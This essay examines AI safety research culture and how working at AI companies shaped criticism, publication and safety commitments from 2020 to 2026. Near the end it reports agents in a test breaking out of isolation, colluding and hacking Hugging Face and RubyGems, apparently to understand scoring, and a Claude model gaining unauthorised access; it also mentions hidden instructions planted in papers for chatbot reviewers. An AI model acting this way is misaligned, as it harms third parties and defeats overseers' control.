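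An ILIAD co-organiser was flattered by the praise for his conference but didn't want it used to attack mainstream research. He shared Wentworth's belief that mathematical theory is neglected and possibly crucial. But he thought demonstrations of alarming behaviour by existing models had probably influenced policy far more than any long conceptual essay. He also thought that talking to current models about their attitudes might matter, since alignment is ultimately about the attitudes of AIs. He saw contempt for mainstream research hardening in parts of the community as its influence declined. A colleague added that anyone who disagrees with the mainstream has to demonstrate their case, ideally by doing better work, because it's easy to fool yourself with philosophically beautiful ideas.

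Wentworth's essay leaves out the benefit to policy. If an experiment persuades a government to slow AI down, it gives theorists more time, even if it teaches them nothing about aligning a superintelligence. Critics of the mainstream answered that such work isn't alignment research and should go by another name. Their objection is reasonable as a matter of honesty towards funders, but it doesn't make the experiments less useful.

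A critic of the mainstream recalled that around 2019 people would say more or less openly that the real problems were too hard, that they needed an income and friends, and that they would therefore work on something else loosely related to safety. He thinks people no longer admit this. If he's right, people were already choosing easier problems in 2019, and only their candour about it has changed.

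### Forum argument against peer review

These quarrels stem from two ways of judging research. On LessWrong, a researcher publishes a long argument, readers criticise it in the comments within hours, and everyone can see whether the writer has an answer. At a machine-learning conference, anonymous reviewers compare a paper with earlier work and usually expect measurements, which favours problems that can be measured.

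Each method has obvious failures. In Transformer's account, conferences take at least three months to publish a paper, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, considers very long given the pace of AI. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many now have ChatGPT do their reviews that one big conference condemned the practice. It also banned researchers from hiding instructions in their papers that would get a chatbot to praise them. Chairs can also overrule good reviewers. Ngo and two colleagues wrote a paper explaining the alignment problem in the terms of modern machine learning, which the reviewers liked but the chair rejected as too speculative. A leading conference eventually published it in 2024.

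The forum is faster and often more thorough. Readers of *What just happened?* got Ngo to retract a claim about Amodei, and did so in public, which anonymous reviewers rarely do. But commenters on LessWrong mostly share its assumptions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has written there that some established academics think its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", the point at which people with a little knowledge are very confident. To join the Alignment Forum, its more selective offshoot, a writer must win the trust of existing members, and a job in alignment isn't enough. This keeps the discussion good by the members' own standards, but it also lets them choose who criticises their work there.

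Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy. Only being too busy has much to do with urgency. The first answer would worry anyone who remembered Karnofsky's complaint in 2012 that the Institute's people blamed outsiders' disagreement on bad reasoning.

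Sam Marks of Anthropic argued for checkable research in his 2026 exchange with Ngo under *What just happened?*. He accused Ngo of glamorising work whose value outsiders can't see. Marks thinks scientists need baselines, simple methods to compare with more complicated ones, and that researchers who skip them nearly always regret it. He also wants research tested in practical use, and says that in interpretability, trying to do something useful with an insight is a good way to "cut through the bullshit" and find out whether it is real. He thinks Ngo overrates people's ability, including his own, to recognise progress by reasoning about it, and that this leaves Ngo open to intellectual fads.

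Marks pointed out that Ngo often praises interpretability, although many interpretability researchers think their field is unhealthy and full of shoddy work. Ngo answered that he admires only part of it, chiefly Chris Olah's early research on how small groups of artificial neurons work together, and the studies that followed it. He doesn't praise the average paper, or the more recent fashion for sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into pieces that people can understand. Both men think much of interpretability is poor, but they disagree about how people find that out.

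Ngo thinks "does this work?" is too narrow a question, because the answer is little more than yes or no. He would like researchers to study debate between AIs as Darwin studied birds and beetles, fascinated by things that others found mundane. His examples of such work are mostly experimental. He praises research on "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, long afterwards, suddenly learns the general rule. He also approves of some discoveries that helped capabilities, provided that somebody was trying to explain a surprise. He objects to engineering that aims only to make the next model behave.

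That removes much of the supposed conflict between essays and data. The remaining question is who can tell good theory from bad while it's being done. Ngo believes that agent foundations is making very important progress, and adds that other scientists often take decades to recognise a breakthrough. That has happened, but people who were wrong have said the same thing, so the argument doesn't help an outsider tell the two apart. Marks's test is much quicker, but it can be applied only to existing systems, and the early community was worried about one that hasn't been built. A method may pass every practical test on today's models and still fail on a system intelligent enough to recognise the test.

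### Outside views of the community

Outside scholars have also studied how people in the field decide what to believe. One group treated effective altruists, people worried about existential risk and AI safety researchers as a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined how this community forms its beliefs through web forums and career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions.

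They concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a student reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus club, learns from a forum which problems are important, takes a job at an AI company on the movement's advice, and writes posts that the next student reads. Because members now work in companies, universities and government, the community's ideas affect policy whether or not outsiders have accepted its arguments. Funding sped this up, especially in 2022, when FTX's foundation paid for much of the expansion.

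The study describes the community but doesn't establish that its reasoning is worse than anyone else's. It deliberately leaves out similar groups, such as AI ethics researchers, who also have their own conferences, funders and shared convictions. A particle physics student could also describe learning from a small circle of people who decide which questions matter. However, experiments can show that everyone in that circle is wrong, and forecasts about superintelligence can't yet be tested this way.

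Transformer adds detail on money and friendship. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It and a few like-minded donors pay for much of the training of new researchers as well as for the nonprofits that hire them. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient and other organisations close to effective altruism. In Berkeley and San Francisco, researchers often live with, date and socialise with people whose work they might need to criticise. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

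Alex Altair, who recently hired for a small research group, says it's much easier to take on somebody he already knows than to vet a stranger from the internet. The early community was at least as closely knit, but its friendships did less harm to outsiders because it had little money to hand out and no influence over governments. Close ties become a bigger problem when one circle controls most of the jobs in a field.

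Fashions can spread quickly under these conditions. Dan Hendrycks has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic funders. Academics who study language models complain that the new recruits ignore earlier research and rediscover existing methods. Two of these academics wrote in 2024 that many of their colleagues had joined in anyway because funders needed grant recipients and there was free pizza.

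In the most serious criticism that Transformer reports, some researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts around fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers were sincere, but they wanted a particular result and read too much into what their animals did. The critics fear that safety researchers, who mostly belong to one close community and already expect dangerous AI, will over-interpret their models' behaviour in the same way. They want stricter methods because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

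This criticism counts more against the early community than against the newcomers. Outsiders can examine the methods of published experiments on scheming and find flaws in them. Nobody could test the Singularity Institute's predictions that way, however carefully it reasoned, because they concerned machines that didn't exist.

### Lower standards or different ones?

Some of the decline that older members describe probably occurred because the number of outstanding researchers grew more slowly than the field. If 6 of the 30 people working on AI risk in 2015 were outstanding, and 30 of the 1,100 in 2025 were, their number would have grown fivefold while their share fell from 20 percent to under 3 percent. A visitor to a Berkeley office would then be right to feel that the conversation had got worse, even though the field was producing more good research than ever.

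Researchers are probably also less familiar with the original argument than they used to be, if the comments about MATS scholars and junior control researchers are right. That matters most for decisions about what to work on, since a benchmark can show that a method does well at a task but not that the task is relevant to extinction. For claims about how existing models behave, experiments and baselines are a better standard than the one they replaced, because an essay could never have settled how much human feedback improves a language model.

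The evidence on willingness to criticise is more worrying, because the arrival of newcomers can't explain the private requests for deletion that Habryka describes. Influential people made those requests, and they had more to protect than anyone in the field did in 2012.

Very little of this rests on data. Nobody has asked informed readers to grade arguments about AI posted on LessWrong in 2012 and 2024 with the names and dates removed. Nobody has followed a group of new researchers to see how many began with Alice's problem and how many left it, which would test Wentworth's selection model fairly directly. MATS could ask its scholars to state the case for extinction risk and the best objections to it, and publish the results. Someone could also plant known errors in twenty safety papers, send the same papers to conference reviewers and to the Alignment Forum, and count how many errors each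 group found.

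## What working at AI companies did to criticism and publication, 2020–2026

Many of the people best placed to criticise AI companies now work for them. A member of the Lightcone team has estimated that the leading companies employ more than half of the field's talent. An employee who sees a danger may keep quiet because the company treats the facts as trade secrets, or because a contract forbids criticism, though a law can cancel such a contract. Others, after a year or two among colleagues who believe in the company, no longer think there is much to criticise, and a law can't do much about that.

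### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing employees choose between their freedom to criticise it and much of their pay. OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. The units they had already earned, called vested equity, were often worth millions of dollars. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that contained a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to say anything negative about the company. Those who signed couldn't reveal that the clause existed.

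OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign. It could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales at which staff could sell their units. OpenAI wasn't listed on a stock exchange, so anyone excluded might have had no way to sell them. Some people had only seven days to sign.

The rule against mentioning the clause did further harm, because outsiders who noticed that former OpenAI researchers rarely criticised the company could reasonably have concluded that the researchers had few complaints.

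Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI and later led the *AI 2027* project, refused to sign, though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Piper's report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and that Altman had signed. Within days OpenAI removed the clause from its exit paperwork, pledged not to cancel vested equity, and released former employees from their promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

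Altman's first point was a weak defence, because a threat like this can silence people even if no one carries it out. Whether he knew is harder to judge, because executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too, though in milder form. A co-founder acknowledged in July 2024 that they had been standard in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and wouldn't enforce the old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern. He also regretted that some agreements had left people unsure whether they could mention the terms. Oliver Habryka had raised the terms publicly on LessWrong shortly before, so in this case the old habit of public questioning got a quick result.

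### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signers was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

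- A company won't forbid criticism of its risks, or punish critics by taking away their money.
- Employees can report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- Employees can discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- If the other channels fail, a company won't retaliate against somebody who makes confidential information about a risk public.

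The last principle would have required the most of companies, since it would let an employee decide that the company's own process had failed. A company could reasonably worry that one mistaken person would reveal something valuable or dangerous. But without it, executives could route every complaint through a process they controlled.

Six of the thirteen signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had dropped its non-disparagement clause by then, so something else was still making its employees cautious. They may have feared losing their jobs, or just being seen as difficult colleagues.

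California turned part of this into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law forbids large AI developers from punishing employees whose work involves assessing or handling serious safety incidents for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or a manager. It also requires an anonymous channel inside the company for their reports. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem gets less protection, as does anyone who goes to the press.

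Much of the silence before 2024 was not required by contract. In *What just happened?* Ngo writes that he can't find any public criticism of OpenAI that Paul Christiano made while he worked there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo says that he and most of his colleagues did no better. He recently found that he had strongly downvoted an old LessWrong post that questioned the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He thinks he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, and he now finds this horrifying. He also recalls people at OpenAI urging one another to be careful in order to preserve their political capital, when mostly they were scared that Altman would be angry with them.

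Ngo acknowledges that declining to criticise an employer is normal. He complains that outsiders trusted OpenAI partly because thoughtful people worked there without objecting, and didn't know that those people would have kept quiet anyway.

### Judgement inside the companies

Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026 that working at an AI company badly distorts people's judgement about safety research. He argued that researchers have an incentive to choose work that improves the product, and little incentive to ask whether a method that works on current models will fail on much more capable ones. He also argued that they come to believe the company's success is good in itself, which he considered a particular problem at Anthropic. He thought they trust what they can see over abstract arguments and overrate what people inside the companies know.

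He also described a subtler pressure. At a company with hundreds of millions of users, researchers can always find another small improvement to make. A researcher who makes a chatbot slightly more honest can point to all the people who use it, and may never get round to a more ambitious project that could fail.

Gao proposed checking his claim against employees' predictions, since people who see the world clearly should predict it well. He thinks the typical employee underestimates both how fast AI will advance and how badly alignment will fail. Another participant replied that many people outside the companies make the same mistakes. Gao's check therefore needs a comparison group, such as forecasters who know the same public facts but don't own shares in an AI company.

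A reader compared the situation to secret government work, citing advice that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave to Henry Kissinger. Ellsberg warned that people who start reading top-secret material soon think everyone without access is a fool. They take two or three years to learn how often the secret material is wrong. In the meantime they can't learn from outsiders, because they keep wondering what an outsider would advise if he knew what they know. Someone in the discussion said this matched their experience exactly, and added that most employees of AI companies hadn't been there long enough to learn how often inside information is wrong.

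Another reader guessed that employees so often call a new product their most aligned model yet because they are comparing it with unreleased models that behaved much worse. If so, their praise is sincere, but it will mislead customers.

Outsiders have biases too. A person who has spent years on LessWrong warning about extinction has friends, readers and perhaps a salary that depend on the warning. Gao accepted this. He thinks LessWrong distorts judgement in roughly the opposite direction from AI companies, and recommends spending time in both places and correcting for both biases. One reader distrusted this advice because people can make almost any view look moderate by choosing the extremes to compare it with. Gao answered that he didn't mean the truth lay halfway. He considers LessWrong much saner than the companies, although he finds some of its habits frustrating.

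Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the safety team "constantly [faces] pressures to set aside what matters most". In the longer passage in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*, he writes more generally that he has seen how hard it is to act on one's values, in himself, in the company and throughout society.

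He deserves credit for including himself, but neither article names a decision in which Anthropic set safety aside. Readers who already distrust the company will take his words as confirmation, while its admirers can reply that every organisation makes compromises.

More testimony of this kind won't settle whether employees' judgement is distorted. Someone whose judgement has shifted gradually may not notice. People who leave unhappy have more reason to write about it than people who stay and think things are fine, and those who stay have a financial reason to think so. But a commenter under *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* observed that people at the companies probably know relevant things that outsiders don't, as well as facing extra incentives. Outsiders who discount their views for bias may therefore be discounting the best information available.

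Money is the most visible of these incentives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. He was speaking only for himself, but disclosed that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. A commenter with Anthropic equity said that the risk of losing money if the company did badly had only a tiny influence on his views. Another reader thought it mattered more that Carlsmith should have no such stake, since people might one day need to rely on his judgement. A third pointed out that a warning can be more credible when it comes from somebody who would lose money if people heeded it.

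The third reader is right about warnings. Reassurance from a shareholder is less convincing for the same reason. Turning down equity removes one source of bias, but an employee's salary, boss and friends at work can still bias them.

### Results that companies keep to themselves

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it much harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former researchers described stricter vetting, and the newspaper reported a six-month embargo on papers about generative AI that the company considered strategically important. In 2017 Google had published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network that ChatGPT and its rivals use. One current researcher couldn't imagine DeepMind publishing such a paper now.

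The early AI safety community should have welcomed some of this secrecy. It had wanted people to withhold ideas that would speed up AI, and a company that hides its best ideas from competitors does that, whatever its motive. If Google had kept the transformer secret for five years, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to build GPT-3.

But according to the same report, the vetting also made it harder to publish results bad for Google. Researchers described resistance to work showing that its Gemini model did worse than competitors' models. They also said the company had stopped a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might have looked like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because they haven't seen the papers.

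One critic of Anthropic was surprised to find that the company had not committed to publishing its safety research, and estimated that its large safety team released only a handful of papers a year. He could understand the secrecy if Anthropic was protecting a commercial advantage, but found it baffling if the research had no commercial value.

In the comments under *What just happened?*, Sam Marks of Anthropic says he has recently been publishing less of his work, and that this may be a sign that he has chosen the wrong problems. He gives three reasons for publishing less. Much of the work is dull, because his team has applied an obvious technique and overcome difficulties specific to Anthropic's training software. Some of it would reveal proprietary details of that software. Some of it makes models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to fight colleagues who want to win the commercial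 race or who worry about helping competitors.

The first of these reasons partly answers the critic's puzzle. A result can have no commercial value and still stay private because nobody thinks it is worth three weeks of writing. Leaving it unpublished may be a mistake, since other companies could run into the same dull problems, but nobody has to be trying to keep them ignorant. In another example, from *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, one participant argues that people who make commercial models more honest are learning a lot about how to supervise AI, and regrets that they don't publish it.

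Marks's last reason combines two motives that are hard to separate. A colleague who worries that a paper will speed up competitors may fear for the company's sales or for humanity, and the paper stays unpublished either way. MIRI's secrecy was easier to interpret because MIRI had no product to protect. MIRI also kept its ideas from everyone who might have used them to build a powerful AI, whereas Anthropic is one of the leading builders and still has any training method it withholds.

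Suppose an AI company finds an inexpensive way to detect when a model is lying. A company concerned mainly with safety has good reason to share the method with its rivals' safety teams, privately if the details are sensitive, while one concerned mainly with sales will keep it as an advantage for its own product. Marks applies a version of this test to himself by asking how he would feel if all developers knew about his research. He would be glad, and he takes this as evidence that he isn't working mainly to help Anthropic win. He would also like companies to be required to devote a substantial share of their computing power to research that they make public.

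Ngo thought Marks's difficulty in publishing came from the kind of work he had chosen. Marks had compared that work to improving the aim of weapons during a war, in the hope of sparing civilians but knowing that the army would also fight better. Ngo liked the comparison and said that weapons researchers have trouble publishing too.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

A company can also influence a research group that it doesn't employ. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The best AI systems solved fewer than 2 percent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge that OpenAI had supported the work.

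Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known this. In January 2025 a contractor complained about it on LessWrong, and one of Epoch's directors replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch held back a separate set for testing.

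Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10 percent of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the company had announced a different version and had probably given that version more computing power. But readers in December needed to know that the company reporting the score had paid for the test and seen the answers.

A hard test with reliable answers helps a company measure its progress, so Epoch's late disclosure also kept the contributing mathematicians from deciding whether to help OpenAI build stronger AI, which some might not have wanted to do. After somebody complained in public, however, Epoch explained itself within days and in some detail.

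### Anthropic's changing commitments

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (July 2023) reported that they also believed leading on safety required building advanced models, since theory and papers weren't enough. A company that stays close to the front can study the most capable models, but if it moves ahead, its rivals have to catch up.

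At first Anthropic indicated that it would try not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2023 it said it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Around the same time, it was telling investors it would build a model ten times more capable than existing ones. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024 and reported that the model beat GPT-4, LessWrong readers argued about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. Some remembered the company's leaders saying in private that it wouldn't advance the frontier, but its public statements were vaguer.

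*What just happened?* criticises Amodei for this vagueness. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly discussed his intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded when Anthropic changed course. He wants anyone who makes a decision like this to state which beliefs it depends on, and to say openly if those beliefs turn out to be false or the reasons change. In August 2026 he observed that no employee had publicly resigned over the change.

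Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was a much clearer commitment. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and required the company to pause if its models reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. The policy allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building its own dangerous AI.

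The commitments then weakened. *What could be more topical on the EAF* reports the charge that Anthropic dropped several of them without openly admitting it. These included promises to plan for pauses, to define each safety level before training models at the level below, and to strongly protect level-3 models against theft by insiders. Anthropic explained the change on theft by saying that, at that level, it mainly worried about amateurs using a model to make weapons, and that it thought stolen copies contributed little to this risk. A critic replied that someone might steal a valuable model for other reasons, and that copies could then spread to anyone.

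In February 2026 Anthropic removed its promise to pause. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that the company replaced the promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", a set of goals that it would publish and grade itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world isn't any safer if one careful company stops while the others race on.

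Kaplan's argument may well be correct, and Anthropic made it openly. But Anthropic had learned that its rivals wouldn't stop, which was foreseeable in 2023 because the race was already under way. It didn't say it had found its models less dangerous than it feared. Anthropic had hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules. When too few did, the promise to pause became hard to keep, but such a promise is useful only if a company keeps it even then.

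*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that investors valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when it made the promise, $380 billion in the month it removed the promise, and $965 billion three months later. The commentator says he can't see inside the company and isn't claiming that the money caused the change. A richer company has more to lose by pausing, but Anthropic was also in a faster race, and the figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

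OpenAI's best-known safety promise failed more quietly. In 2023 the company pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence. Critics say its Superalignment team never received that share, and that the wording may not have required OpenAI to supply any of it until 2027. Two of the team's leading members quit in 2024. According to Semafor's summary, they said the company put financial gain ahead of reducing the danger.

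In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed ways Anthropic had changed. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the list and Amodei's reply. Calvin's examples include $500 billion in deals for computing power, the new scaling policy, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. He also cites a draft bill, which Anthropic shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state law on AI. He quotes the company as saying that "you can't do safety from second place", a position very different from trying not to advance the frontier.

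Amodei replied at length, describing some of Calvin's items as ordinary and listing sacrifices that Anthropic had made for safety or on principle. It had supported SB 53 and controls on chip exports, filtered requests about biology very aggressively, delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and clashed with the American defence department. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, though he thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

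Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for its principles. But Calvin's list is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next safety policy, because it shows that an outsider can't treat a particular promise as settled.

### What employees and companies disclosed in 2026

Some employees of AI companies have still voiced concerns publicly. In July 2026 more than 1,100 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement warning that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that industry, government and society might need "the option to buy time". They also acknowledged that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

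This suggests that company employees still dare to mention danger. In 2024 every current OpenAI employee who signed the *Right to Warn* letter had withheld their name. But the later statement was easier to sign, since it criticised the race in general rather than any particular company. The heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed it, so their employees risked little by agreeing. Ngo is wary of group statements because nobody in the group has to answer for them, and he would rather individuals explained their own opinions.

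Some individuals did so that September, though only as they left. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Ngo's observation about resignations was out of date within weeks. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before, explained his departure the same week. He was going to METR to evaluate AI systems independently, Rai reported in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026). Benton thought a company could lose control of its AI without the public ever finding out, and wanted companies to disclose accidents and near misses.

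An incident that summer had already tested how much they would disclose. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that somebody had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably done it during a test of their hacking abilities, and said so publicly. On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the incident.

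METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported facts that were unflattering to OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI's own report attributed the episode to models using misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks, and called it the most severe activity of this kind that the company had yet identified from its models.

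OpenAI deserves credit for letting two outside organisations, METR and Redwood, investigate and publish. But OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole affair secret, because the victim had announced the break-in first. And METR and Redwood could study the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI gave them access to it.

On 11 September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. On 9 September Anthropic had disclosed that an early version of one of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to a real system in January. This was the fourth such case Anthropic had found, and the company had expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts. The search was impressively large, but the public still learned of the January incident eight months after it happened.

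How a company describes an incident also matters. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its hacking incidents were best understood as the result of a badly configured test, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked this back. The configuration may explain how a model reached the real internet, but not why the model then attacked what it found there.

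### Should worried people work there?

All this affects a decision many young researchers face about whether to work at an AI company. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, has long listed jobs at these companies. Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns against the development of AGI, argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* that even the companies' safety jobs do harm. In Ellen's view, safety methods make products easier to sell, findings about dangerous abilities can inspire somebody to build them, and looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealists and lobby politicians. The company can also change an employee's duties, so that somebody hired to study risk ends up improving the next model.

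80,000 Hours disagreed. It thought a job at an AI company, even outside the safety teams, could be the best step for some of its readers, partly because they would gain skills and connections. It had also published warnings about working for an organisation that might do enormous harm. Ellen's most practical complaint was that people could click through from the job board to an application without seeing those warnings, and he suggested linking to them in each listing.

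A commenter under Ellen's post made the usual case for joining an AI company. If a worried researcher turns down a job, somebody less skilled and less worried will take it. Colleagues also influence one another, so a company where many people fear extinction will behave differently from one where nobody does. The commenter thought even a job improving capabilities might do good, because managers can dismiss a safety specialist's fears more easily than an engineer's, and engineers see projects that the safety team doesn't.

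The argument about replacement is easy to misuse, in a way that a commenter under *What just happened?* called "a kind of accounting fraud". As an invented example, suppose a worried researcher would add 10 units a year to the company's capabilities and 10 to safety, while the next candidate would add 9 and 6. If the company would otherwise hire that candidate, joining adds only 1 unit of capabilities and 4 of safety. If the job would otherwise stay empty, joining adds 10 of each. The mistake is to take credit for all 10 units of safety but blame for only 1 unit of capabilities.

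Influence on colleagues is harder to measure, and it works in both directions. Ngo thinks nearly all the value of his and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI came from learning to deal with people who might be deceiving them and passing on those lessons. Neither had planned this, and he thinks most of the other alignment researchers there got worse at it. Another commenter said more bluntly that people who join the empire occasionally leak its invasion plans, but far more often end up helping it.

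Jan Kulveit pointed out that Kokotajlo's warnings attracted attention because he had worked at OpenAI. A wiser Kokotajlo might have refused the job, and then hardly anyone would have heard of him or praised his integrity. Ngo admitted that this applied to him too, since he was recommending sacrifice while having money and prestige that he owed partly to OpenAI. It doesn't follow that joining is a good plan, because for every employee who leaves and becomes famous for a warning, there may be dozens, though nobody has counted, who meant to speak up and never did.

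Nick Joseph, a senior researcher at Anthropic, has given sensible advice to people considering capabilities work at an AI company. He recommends asking employees how their work leads to a better outcome, then asking safety researchers inside and outside the company whether they believe that explanation. He also advises applicants to look at the company's record and decide whether they are confident it will still be following the same plan in five years. Anthropic's own 2023 promise to pause lasted less than three years.
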